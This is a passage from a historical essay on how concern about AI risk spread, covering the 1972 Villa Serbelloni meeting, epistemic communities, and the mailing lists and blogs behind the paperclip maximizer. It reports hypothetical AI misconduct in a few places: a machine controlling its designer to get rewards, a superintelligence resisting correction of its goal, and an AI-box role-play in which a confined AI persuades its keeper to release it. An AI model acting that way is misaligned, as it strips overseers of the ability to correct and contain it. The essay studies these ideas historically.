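Haas tested his theory on efforts to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. His case study, *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), drew on more than 35 interviews. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, were releasing chlorine in the stratosphere that destroyed ozone. The hypothesis got little publicity until they presented it at a large chemistry conference that September.

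Over the following decade, a group of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials formed around the problem. They shared a policy aim of limiting CFCs and a causal belief about chlorine, which they could test by comparing their models with atmospheric measurements. In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported large seasonal losses of ozone over Antarctica. In September 1987 countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, and in 1990, 93 countries agreed to a ban. Haas argued that the group's most important achievement was influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, because their decisions changed the situation for other governments and companies.

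A list of members drawn from Haas's work, *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, includes Rowland, Molina and Farman, but also Richard Benedick and John Negroponte of the US State Department. Counting officials as members makes the theory harder to test, because a community that includes the people who make a policy will always seem to have influenced it.

Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, gives companies a more central role, since ozone depletion could be solved mainly through technology. On this view, experts had an easier task because industry could replace CFCs. The two explanations are compatible, because there was little reason to replace CFCs until somebody had shown that they were harmful.

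An epistemic community can also be less united than the ozone scientists were. Adler (1992) found that the American experts who shaped nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground against their rivals. Their ideas led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, about two weeks before the AI researchers met in Italy.

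### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

*The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) is the fullest account of that meeting and draws on archives in New York and London. The meeting was the idea of Donald Michie, who headed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh and had been a wartime codebreaker and a close friend of Good's. Michie began corresponding with the Rockefeller Foundation in August 1970, and it agreed to host the meeting at its conference center, Villa Serbelloni. His first title was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By 1972 this had become "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research", which left more room for discussing benefits.

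Michie and John McCarthy met with the other participants from June 11 to 15. The others were Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse University, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland whom Michie invited as a layman. Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a genuine member of the conference. But the villa's director, William Olson, classed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee", and Green's outline of the discussion doesn't mention her. Olson also thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

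Michie's selection of papers included Good's article on the ultraintelligent machine, so the participants had access to the argument for an intelligence explosion. It also included a critical article by Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who later became the best-known critic of AI from inside the field, and a paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, a former Edinburgh colleague. Gregory, who did not attend, thought the most important questions might concern the ethics of responsibility, and that nobody could settle them by measuring outcomes. Wiener's 1960 article was not in the selection.

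Green's outline lists the risks that the group discussed:

- People could lose freedom by handing decisions over to machines.
- They could lose control of systems too complex to understand.
- Automatic networks running a city could disregard human values.
- Machine intelligence could help "political megalomaniacs".
- Democracies could become tyrannical, with better means of detecting, persuading and coercing people.
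- Countries could compete ruthlessly to develop machine intelligence.

The second and third of these come close to AI risk, although the group was thinking more about control of a city's services than about human survival. Participants also suggested countermeasures, such as government monitoring of access to large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs. They could not agree whether merging people and intelligent machines into "mixed societies" would be good or bad.

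At the end they signed a joint conclusion. They acknowledged that computing and automation were already having important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop to any significant degree. They did not commit to any further work.

### Was it too early?

Powell says McCarthy thought it was "too early to speculate". She took the phrase from a 2016 book by the AI researcher Margaret Boden, who also wrote that McCarthy had refused to attend the meeting. Powell shows that this is wrong. Better evidence of what McCarthy thought is a letter he sent Michie on April 21, 1972, setting out the position he would take at the meeting. He wrote it on Stanford computer science department letterhead, although Powell's list of participants places him at MIT.

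In the letter, McCarthy speculated that it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, and that this might take five years or five hundred. Once a machine was as intelligent as a person, he thought, the next generation of computers would make it much more intelligent. He thought machines were unlikely to want power, since somebody would have to go to the trouble of programming them to want it. He also expected people to devise adequate safeguards and AI to help them foresee the consequences of their decisions.

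McCarthy made an exception for systems that improve themselves in ways people don't understand. He pointed out that if a machine's purpose is to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him. He considered existing work of this kind too primitive to be dangerous, and preferred to build AI by first understanding intelligence. He concluded that policy on machines at or above the human level could wait until people knew more about them. He ended by doubting that the conference was useful and said the participants might "just waste each other's time".

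McCarthy's button example weakens his argument that machines would want power only if somebody programmed them to. An ordinary-looking goal would have given the machine in it a reason to control people, as with the machines in Omohundro's 2008 argument. McCarthy could treat this as a side issue because he expected researchers to take a different approach. As Powell notes, the field later largely abandoned that approach for neural networks, whose inner workings people understand much less well.

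Powell calls the group's claim that it was too early "disingenuous", and attributes it to fear for their funding and to their own confident speculation. The evidence about funding is strongest for Michie. In April 1971 he planned to discuss only threats, such as unemployment and military dangers. By the time of the meeting he knew that Lighthill's report was about to turn British money away from his work, and the agenda also covered benefits. But it is fairer to call McCarthy mistaken than disingenuous. He depended on American military money, which Lighthill did not threaten, and his letter gives a consistent reason for postponing policy, which he repeated the following year in his memo on ARPA's support for AI.

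### The poll

Michie (1973) described the meeting in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature* that February, and reported an opinion poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or close to machine intelligence. One question concerned the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others "substantial", and a few "overwhelming".

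Sources disagree about how the poll was run. According to Powell, it was the questionnaire that Michie gave participants at Villa Serbelloni on the first and last days and later distributed more widely. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* considers it unclear whether Michie ran the poll, because his article says so little about the method. It adds that a table in a 1973 paper by Oscar Firschein and Stephen Coles seems to give the same results. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts 63 respondents instead of 67. Nobody reports how many people answered the question about takeover, or how they were chosen.

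Even so, the poll is the best evidence that AI risk was a familiar idea among computer scientists in 1972, and that many of them did not dismiss it. Most respondents thought success in the field would enrich human culture rather than cause it to decline. Almost everyone also expected human-level machines to be more than 20 years away, and many expected 50 years or longer, so a respondent could consistently call the ultimate risk substantial and see no reason to work on it for decades.

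### Michie tries to continue

Michie described the discussion in Italy as an early stage of a study he expected to take several years. He asked for £4,000 to consult the same people over two years, along with outside witnesses on education and politics, which he admitted the meeting had treated superficially. His request is one of the few known from before 2000 for money to study the subject. Balfour advised against it because there "seemed rather little support" for the idea among the others.

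Michie then tried to bring the group together on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. His main correspondent on the subject was now Balfour, the only member of the group who did not work in AI or computing, and Michie's letters show his frustration with the other members. He looked elsewhere for what he called "broadening influences", and invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian, and Shirley Williams, a minister in Britain's Labour government. In 1977 he brought up social implications at a machine intelligence workshop in Leningrad. He also proposed an undergraduate course on the subject at Edinburgh, but none of these efforts produced a standing group.

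Michie was an established AI researcher who believed that science and technology were on balance good for people, so he wrote a hostile review when Weizenbaum published a book attacking AI researchers in 1976. He spent years trying to organize his colleagues around the risks of machine intelligence, but he could not get them to come to a meeting on a Greek island.

### Why no community formed

The group at Villa Serbelloni had no common account of the danger. Bobrow wanted the government to control large data sets, McCarthy wanted to wait, and Michie wanted more debate and education. They also had no way to settle their differences. Michie conceded in *Nature* that there was no objective basis for predicting how fast machine intelligence would develop or what it would do to society, so he collected opinions. When Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis two years later, other scientists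 could test it with instruments and chemistry, but no instrument could detect a future takeover by machines.

Officials were not asking for advice either. In 1972 the British government was deciding whether to keep funding AI. Taylor, who had spent five years at ARPA, and Michie, who knew a cabinet minister, had access to officials. But Haas's theory begins with officials who know they have a problem, and nobody in government thought intelligent machines were one.

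Haas's theory explains why the meeting had no effect on governments better than it explains why the researchers lost interest, because it is about experts who already care enough to act together and explains less about how they come to do so. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, notes that most studies look narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. Few people study communities that did not form, and this case suggests that bringing the right people together isn't enough to form one if most of them think the problem can wait.

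### Do AI researchers qualify now?

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) argues that AI researchers have since formed an epistemic community, with recognized expertise, shared causal beliefs and tests of validity, and common policy projects. Belfield cites their actions since 2013 as evidence. More than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, and more than 8,000 people signed that year's letter on safe and beneficial AI. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, the company's contract with the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it.

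Belfield then applied five conditions that Cross had identified for such a community to be persuasive:

1. The issue is uncertain and politically prominent.
2. The experts have access to decision makers and understand them.
3. Respected numerical data exist, the issue involves technical systems, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions.
4. The experts try to influence an early or technical stage of policymaking.
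5. They are credible, and more united than their competitors.

Belfield thought all five conditions favored AI researchers in 2020, though he was least sure that the fifth would last and noted doubts about whether researchers were united on military AI. The participants of 1972 could have met the second and fourth conditions, but there was no data about their subject, no political interest in it and little unity among them.

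His examples mostly concern weapons, ethics and the conduct of employers. A person can refuse to build weapons for the Pentagon and still consider a machine takeover absurd, so agreement about weapons work doesn't show agreement about takeover. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, described the experts as already divided into "presentists", who wanted attention for AI's near-term effects, and "futurists", who wanted it for the long-term effects.

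More recent surveys also find division. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs. One cluster tends to see AI as a controllable tool, and the other as an agent that its users may not be able to control. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent thought that people generally overstate these risks. An expert could hold both opinions, so these figures alone do not show how much the experts agree.

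Answers to specific questions are more useful because they reveal causal beliefs. Field asked whether people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, the question Wiener and Good had raised. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 1.29 and academics 2.93. About 63 percent of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", a later name for the tendency Omohundro described. The gap between the groups is large, but its exact size is uncertain because only about 10 percent of the people Field contacted replied, and only about ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship.

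A much bigger survey, which University College London sent to researchers in more than 90 countries, asked "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that, of 3,718 answers, about 3 percent named existential risk and 4 percent named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at about 11 percent. Karanam rightly concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction. But the survey did not ask whether they believed in the risk, and someone who worries most about criminals using AI may also think that losing control of it is possible.

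The table gives a rough score for the most likely candidate at four dates. Haas's definition also requires recognized expertise, so the table has a separate row for it.

| | 1972 | 2000 | 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | Participants at Villa Serbelloni | Founders of the Singularity Institute | Signatories of the open letter on beneficial AI | Full-time AI safety researchers |
| Recognized expertise | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
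| Shared values | Partly | Yes | Yes, in general terms | Mostly |
| Shared causal beliefs | No | Yes, in an intelligence explosion | No | Mostly |
| Shared tests of validity | No, only forecasts and opinions | No, only arguments | Only for existing systems | Partly, through experiments on existing systems |
| Common policy aim | No | Yes, to build a superintelligence | Partly, more research | Partly, more safety work but no agreed limits |

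The Singularity Institute's founders in 2000 agreed with one another, as the 1972 group had not, but they had hardly any of that group's standing. By 2015 many people with standing had signed a letter supporting safety research, which did not require them to agree on what the danger was.

The last column would look worse if the candidate were the whole field of AI, which Field found to be split on the causal beliefs that matter most. A community could still exist within the field, because Haas never expected a whole discipline to qualify. Safety researchers are a group within AI, roughly as Keynesians are within economics. If Belfield made a mistake, it was looking for the community in too large a group.

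Unlike Michie, safety researchers also have officials asking for their advice. After the Bletchley summit, governments backed an International AI Safety Report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Ninety-six experts contributed to its first full edition, published in January 2025. They reported that opinions on loss of control ranged from implausible to likely, and they recommended no particular policies. The ozone scientists, by contrast, had told governments what was causing the damage and which chemicals to restrict.

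Adler's factions show that a divided community can still influence a treaty if its members agree on enough to recommend something. Safety researchers agree that companies and governments should do more to test and control AI systems, but they disagree about how fast anyone should build more powerful ones. Most of those in Field's survey wanted machines to surpass the best human scientists at science eventually but not soon, while others work for companies that are trying to build such machines as quickly as they can.

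## Mailing lists and blogs as informal research networks

In the 1970s Michie could not bring enough colleagues to a Greek island to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence. By the 1990s people interested in the subject could find one another by email. Many of the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared on mailing lists and blogs before a university press published the book. Sociologists of science already called informal networks of this kind "invisible colleges".

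### Invisible colleges

In the 1640s the chemist Robert Boyle wrote about an "invisible college", a circle of natural philosophers without a building or a charter. The historian Derek de Solla Price revived the phrase in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). There were now too many journals for anyone to follow, so the leading people in a specialty, perhaps a hundred of them, kept up by exchanging drafts and visiting one another's laboratories. By the time a result appeared in print, the people best able to use it had often known about it for months.

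Price wanted sociologists to study these groups, and invited several to a small conference in his office at Yale. Diana Crane recalled in *How Scientists Communicate* (1989) that the first studies had to establish whether scientists in a research area formed groups at all or simply read each other's papers. She then studied 102 authors in mathematics and 221 in rural sociology. Her 1972 book, as quoted in Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*, used the term for a smaller set of people in a research area who communicate with one another. She later called her model "highly speculative" because it described change over time, while her data came from a single point in time.

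The concept has remained loosely defined. The sociologist Harry Collins cautioned that whether a network counts as a group is partly a matter of definition, and Zuccala (2006) was still trying to develop a definition scholars could agree on.

An invisible college requires much less of its members than the epistemic communities Haas described. Its members don't need to be recognized experts or want anything from a government. They can disagree about causes and remedies, as long as they keep answering each other.

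### How a network becomes a field

Nicholas Mullins, who was also at Price's conference, asked how such a network turns into an established field. Mullins (1972), in *The development of a scientific specialty*, used four kinds of tie between researchers: serious discussion of current work, joint authorship, teaching, and work in the same laboratory. As these ties multiply, a group can pass through four stages:

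1. Normal. A few researchers see a problem in the same new way, but may not know each other.
2. Network. Pairs and threes of them talk regularly, and some write together or recruit students.
3. Cluster. Several established researchers and their students gather in one or a few places. The group has a name that outsiders recognize.
4. Specialty. The students get jobs elsewhere, and institutions routinely train and hire people for the field.

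Mullins thought most groups never reach the final stage. A network needs a research success to keep going, and a cluster needs a leader who organizes people, a place to train them and an agreed program of work.

His case was the phage group, which studied viruses that infect bacteria to find out how genes work. Max Delbrück, a German physicist, had a junior post at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid half his salary so he could spend half his time on biology. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), Delbrück met the Italian refugee Salvador Luria at the end of 1940, and they arranged to experiment together the next summer at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island.

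Delbrück and Luria had their main success in 1943. Some bacteria survive an attack by phages, and nobody knew whether contact with the virus made them resistant or whether they had already mutated by chance. Luria saw that growing many separate cultures could settle the question. If contact caused resistance, every culture should have about the same number of survivors. If mutations came at random times, a culture with an early mutation would have many survivors and the others few. The numbers varied widely, so the bacteria had mutated before they met the virus. That year they also brought in Alfred Hershey, whose later experiment with Martha Chase persuaded geneticists that genes are made of DNA.

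Delbrück realized that he would not get enough students by ordinary means, so he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor. Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, dates the first one to 1945. Two years later Delbrück moved to the California Institute of Technology, which gave the group a second center. National Academies Press' *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück* reports that about as many recruits came from the physical sciences as from biology. One recruit was Gunther Stent, who later wrote the article on premature discoveries.

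Harvey (2012), who compiled the *Social Research Glossary*, objects that Mullins made this look like natural growth when Delbrück and a few other physicists had set out to take over part of biology. Harvey also points out that people named the group only in retrospect, and that Mullins didn't try to explain how researchers get funding. These are fair criticisms of the model as an explanation, but it still works as a checklist for comparing networks.

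### From the Extropians list to LessWrong

The AI-risk network is easier to study than the phage group was, because most of its members' conversations are still online. The oldest of its forums, the Extropians mailing list, opened in 1991 for people who expected technology to overcome human limits such as aging. Subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, and the public archive starts in 1996. AI was only one of their subjects. The archive's index for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages, on topics that include Ebola, cryonics and the Darwin Awards.

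Email alone can't explain why the network formed when it did, because computer professionals' campaign against nuclear war had grown out of an electronic discussion ten years earlier.

In February 2000 Yudkowsky started a narrower list called SL4, short for "Shock Level 4", the top of a scale he had invented for how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. The list eventually held more than 21,000 messages. The Singularity Institute opened the same year, and SL4 subscribers discussed its documents, sometimes harshly. On May 9, 2003, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, complained in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) that the institute ignored politics. He objected to its view that any AI regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". Yudkowsky (2003) answered just after midnight in *Re: SIAI's flawed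 friendliness analysis*, which he posted to SL4 and to a list about general AI. A journal would have taken months to print the same exchange. The exchange also shows how far the network was from having a common policy aim.

Blogs brought in more readers. In November 2006 Robin Hanson, an economist who had been active among the Extropians, started Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky became its other main writer. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in which they argued in 2008 about whether one machine could improve itself so fast that no one else could keep up. Hanson thought that progress would be spread across the whole economy, as it had been in the past. Shane Legg, who cofounded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, commented on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. In early 2009 Yudkowsky's posts moved to a new site, LessWrong,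 where readers could publish their own posts and vote on other people's.

The table compares the two groups. The dates in the last column are a judgment, because the boundaries between Mullins's stages are vague.

| Stage | Phage research | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Physicists interested in the gene, 1930s | Turing, Wiener, Good and Vinge, 1951–1993 |
| Network | Delbrück, Luria and Hershey, 1940–1944 | Extropians from 1991, SL4 from 2000 |
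| Cluster | Cold Spring Harbor from 1945, Caltech from 1947 | Groups in California and Oxford from 2005, LessWrong from 2009 |
| Specialty | Molecular biology departments, 1960s | A research center at Berkeley from 2016, training programs in the 2020s |

The phage group took about five years to grow from a meeting of two people to a regular course. The AI-risk network took roughly three times as long to reach the same stage, without the kind of research success that Mullins thought a network needed. Its members could not run an experiment on superintelligence over a summer, and arguments and private donations kept the network going instead. It also had little access to graduate students, whom Mullins considered essential, because few of its members taught at universities.

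### The paperclip maximizer

The best-known example in writing about AI risk is a machine that turns the world into paperclips, and the archives show how it developed.

The exchange began in late 1998, when Bostrom wrote to the Extropians list that he was not at all certain that a superintelligence would be moral. He thought it might be able to recognize what is good, but that being motivated to do it was "a different question". He therefore wanted its designers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival. Yudkowsky (1998), replying on December 6, called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that designers might get the values wrong, and that a machine with a rigid rule to keep people alive might do so forever and prevent them from relieving even their own boredom. He wanted to program the machine to look for the correct moral answers instead.

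By 2003 Yudkowsky had come to agree with Bostrom on the question. The earliest known use of the paperclip example is in his message to the Extropians mailing list of March 11, 2003, where he described a pure intelligence devoted to making an infinite number of paperclips. He mentioned the example in passing, without presenting it as new.

In the summer of 2003, Bostrom used the paperclip example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany. Well-meaning programmers make a mistake, and a superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips converts first the Earth and then parts of space into factories. Bostrom also explained why it would resist correction. A machine judges each option by its current goal, and changing that goal would lead to fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Omohundro published his more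 general version of this argument five years later.

Bostrom found hope in the same reasoning, which implied that an initially friendly superintelligence will want to stay friendly. He recommended building one, "with great care, as soon as possible", partly because it could protect people from dangerous nanotechnology.

It isn't clear who thought of the example first. Bostrom must have written his paper before the conference, and Yudkowsky believes he used the example in an even earlier message. In 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, apparently without success. But the paper clearly draws on the network. Its ten references include a discussion from the magazine *Extropy Online* and two works Yudkowsky had self-published, including *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*.

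The other was a web page about a role-playing exercise, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded the other player to let him out. Bostrom cited it as preliminary experimental evidence that confinement might fail. The players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could judge how persuasive Yudkowsky was.

After that the paperclip example spread quickly. In September 2003 Bostrom was a guest in SL4's chat room. In a message to the list in February 2004, Yudkowsky mentioned "making lots of paperclips" without explaining it, as if every reader would understand. By 2010 someone was commenting on LessWrong in the character of a paperclip maximizer called Clippy. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also became coauthors, drafting *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2011) as a chapter for a Cambridge University Press handbook. In 2012 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson used paperclips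 on his blog to explain why calling such a machine a psychopath misses the point, since human norms never applied to it. The example appeared in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* two years later.

The lesson of the paperclip maximizer changed as the example spread. In Bostrom's paper, people give the machine the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that people might try to give a machine a good goal and find that its training had produced an arbitrary one. The LessWrong wiki now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer" to avoid the confusion. A peer-reviewed first statement might have settled the meaning, although a journal in 2003 would probably have rejected it.

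### What holds the community together

Ahmed and colleagues, in their 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, studied what had become of this network. They borrowed Knorr Cetina's idea of an epistemic culture, and asked which social, intellectual and organizational practices develop and maintain the AI safety community. They examined four places where it does its work:

- Web forums and career advice
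- Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive
- Research papers on AI safety
- Prize competitions

The article opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a group that reads *Superintelligence*, starts following the forums, takes a job building language models, and spends free time on safety papers posted to those forums. In Ahmed and colleagues' account, recruiting people and producing knowledge support each other in this way, and shared moral convictions unite the community. Many of these convictions come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organizations bring the community's ideas there.

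Ahmed and colleagues describe well how people join the community, but their account of what members believe is weaker, because studying the places where a community recruits and rewards its members is likely to make it look more united than it is. Hanson and Hibbard belonged to the same network as Yudkowsky but rejected some of his central claims. Other fields also have career advisers, forecasts and prizes, and comparing the community with one of them would have shown which practices are unusual. They call the group an epistemic community, but in a looser sense than Haas's, since they require only clearly defined shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

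### Gains and costs

The network's greatest benefit was keeping the subject alive. For about 15 years, people could work out arguments about superintelligence in public without approval from a journal, department or grant committee. Researchers afraid of embarrassment could read the lists without posting.

Speed was another advantage of mailing lists and blogs, and some safety researchers still value it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, saying that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. But most machine learning researchers now post their papers online before review, so speed no longer distinguishes the network much.

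Private vocabulary saved time for people who already knew the argument, but it made the argument harder for willing outsiders to learn. This became clearer as outsiders started to pay attention. In March 2016 Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, which steps of the argument he rejected. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but found the other statements in the first step so full of jargon that he didn't know whether he agreed with them. That step was the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that a machine of any intelligence can have almost any goal. Bostrom had made much the same point to the Extropians in 1998 in plain words.

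The network also developed a stigma. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told *Transformer* that until recently most academics considered the community "very fringe". He had written on LessWrong in 2023 that some of the site's claims lead established researchers to think its users are too ignorant to know how ignorant they are. He also listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. The Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people whom existing members trust, and a job in alignment research is not enough.

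Insularity also wastes effort. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, many of them trained in the safety community, rediscover existing methods. *Transformer* has some credibility as a critic of this insularity because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds much of the field. Safety researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) also commonly named insularity when asked about their community's big mistakes.

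Universities have become much more interested in the risks of machine intelligence. Applications to MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. The network's habits probably did not cause most of the earlier delay, because the 2009 AAAI panel had read Good and Vinge, whose work can be understood without a glossary, and was still skeptical.

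In July 2026, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, criticized how the field checks its results now that it publishes papers. None of the ten alignment papers Navaie examined cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie proposes a code of evidence with eight principles, under which researchers would treat a safety claim as false until it had survived severe tests.

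The sample was only ten papers, and Navaie coded them alone. If they were a random sample, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 percent. The measure is also strict, because other teams usually replicate a result after the paper appears, too late for the paper to cite the replication. Without a matching sample of ordinary machine learning papers, the pilot can't show that alignment research is worse than neighboring fields. Navaie argues that it has to be better, since a mistaken claim that a powerful system is safe could do far more harm than a mistaken benchmark score.

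## Why small outsider groups took up the risk first

Computer scientists were among the first people to have email, but few of them joined the mailing lists where people discussed superintelligence. Many of the people who did join were transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans far beyond current limits. According to one theory from anthropology, small voluntary groups have a special need for enormous dangers, which might explain why this group took up the danger of superintelligence.

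### Grid and group

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky applied this theory, known as cultural theory, to modern America in *Risk and Culture* (1982). Nobody can worry about every danger, so they asked how a society chooses which ones to worry about. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in his review for The New York Review of Books, repeats their example of a people in Zaire who suffered from fever, leprosy, ulcers and parasites but singled out barrenness, bronchitis and lightning for concern.

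Douglas and Wildavsky argued that communities choose which dangers to fear in ways that support how they live together. The Hima, cattle herders in Uganda, believed that people who drank milk after eating vegetables, without fasting in between, would contaminate the cows. Because of this belief, the farmers living among them could not keep cows, and the Hima remained a separate people.

The theory classifies ways of life by two dimensions, and *Integrating Sociological and Psychological Approaches to Public Perceptions of Environmental Risks* (Marris, Langford and O'Riordan, 1996) explains both. "Group" is how far a person belongs to bounded units that make decisions for their members. "Grid" is how far rules imposed from outside, such as those about rank or sex, determine what a person may do. Combining the two dimensions gives four ways of life. The attitudes in the table come from that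 paper and from *Pollution as Moral Coercion* (Wildavsky, 1982), an essay for a libertarian journal.

| Way of life | Group | Grid | Attitude to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Strong | Many rules | Trusts technology that experts approve, fears crime and disorder |
| Egalitarianism | Strong | Few rules | Distrusts large institutions, fears irreversible catastrophes they might cause |
| Individualism | Weak | Few rules | Treats risk as opportunity, fears regulation |
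| Fatalism | Weak | Many rules | Leaves danger to luck |

### Why a small group might need a vast danger

Douglas and Wildavsky divided American society into a center, made up of the powerful public and private institutions, and a border, where protest groups form. They called many of these groups sects, whether or not they were religious. Their argument about them has five steps:

1. Members join by choice and treat each other as equals, so nobody has much authority to settle a quarrel or make anyone stay.
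2. Such groups therefore tend to split.
3. A shared belief that the world outside is wicked and threatening helps to hold members together.
4. The most useful danger is vast, hidden and irreversible, and the center is to blame for it. People can repair a broken machine, but a threat to human life itself seems to require a completely different society. A hidden danger is also hard to disprove.
5. Border groups therefore take up such dangers while the center is still complacent.

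One of their cases was the Sierra Club, an old and fairly hierarchical conservation society. When it grew quickly, longtime members worried that it would lose its character and outvoted its leader, who left and founded the more egalitarian Friends of the Earth to fight pollution.

The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth explains only why a danger would be useful to a group, not how its members came to believe in it. Perhaps groups with smaller causes fell apart and only those with enormous ones survived, but testing this would require records of the groups that failed. Hacking called the book's theoretical map "scanty and ill-tested". The fifth step has clear exceptions, since chemists warned about the ozone layer and biologists about recombinant DNA.

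Hacking also objected that some pollution is real. A herder who eats vegetables doesn't generally make his cows sick, but industrial pollutants do make people sick. When Wildavsky advised libertarians on how to answer environmentalists, he mocked a list of the sects' alarms, starting with the claim that the earth was exceeding its carbon budget. That warning has held up better than his dismissal of it. A danger that a group needs may also be real, so cultural theory cannot show that a warning is false. Hacking suggested that a world of rapidly changing technology might need more border groups, to force new dangers on people's attention in time.

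### The Extropians as a border group

*Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier 2024) traces modern transhumanism to British socialist scientists of the 1920s, who thought capitalism had to be abolished before humanity could be transformed. By the late 1980s the movement's most energetic branch was libertarian. In 1988 Max More, a student at the University of Southern California, started the magazine *Extropy* with a fellow student. The Extropians drew on the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and most wanted private contracts to replace the state altogether, including its police, armed forces and money. More's cofounder proposed a settlement in international waters that would not be a state.

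The Extropians and the rationalists around LessWrong, many of whom came from the same network, fit some of the argument about sects. They were few, they joined by choice, and nobody could give them orders. They also split, as when Bostrom and some other Extropians founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make room for people with other politics. The danger they took up was vast, and Bostrom thought people could not learn to avoid it by trial and error, the way they can with wars and natural disasters. Wildavsky had argued that doom appeals to sects for almost the same reason, that it rules out gradual adjustment.

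Cultural theory fits other parts of this history badly. Subscribers could leave the Extropians' mailing list with one message, so the group probably belongs among the individualists, with weak boundaries and few rules. The Extropians also criticized the center for being too cautious. According to Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, they considered the US Food and Drug Administration their greatest enemy and accused it of "safety fascism". Cultural theory predicts this attitude from individualists, but it also predicts that they will play down the risks of technology, and the first organization concerned with AI risk came out of this circle. That organization, the Singularity Institute, had originally aimed to build a superintelligence itself, so its founders could hardly blame the whole danger on the center.

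A defender of the theory could answer that the people who worried had stopped being individualists. Bostrom is the best evidence. From 2002 he argued that states should cooperate against existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential, and that preventing extinction could justify violating national sovereignty. He also thought markets would not pay enough for prevention. Bell and Taillandier say his proposals departed significantly from More's rejection of the state.

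However, Bostrom moved toward expert institutions and strong global governance, which is closer to hierarchy than to an egalitarian sect. Hierarchists are also supposed to be calm about technology that experts manage. He still hoped for superintelligence. The Singularity Institute, which was also worried, did not make the same move and still had no faith in government regulation in 2003. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds that transhumanist ideas about superintelligence, like those about cryonics and nanotechnology, remained within postwar liberalism and relied on rationally adding up individual interests over the long term.

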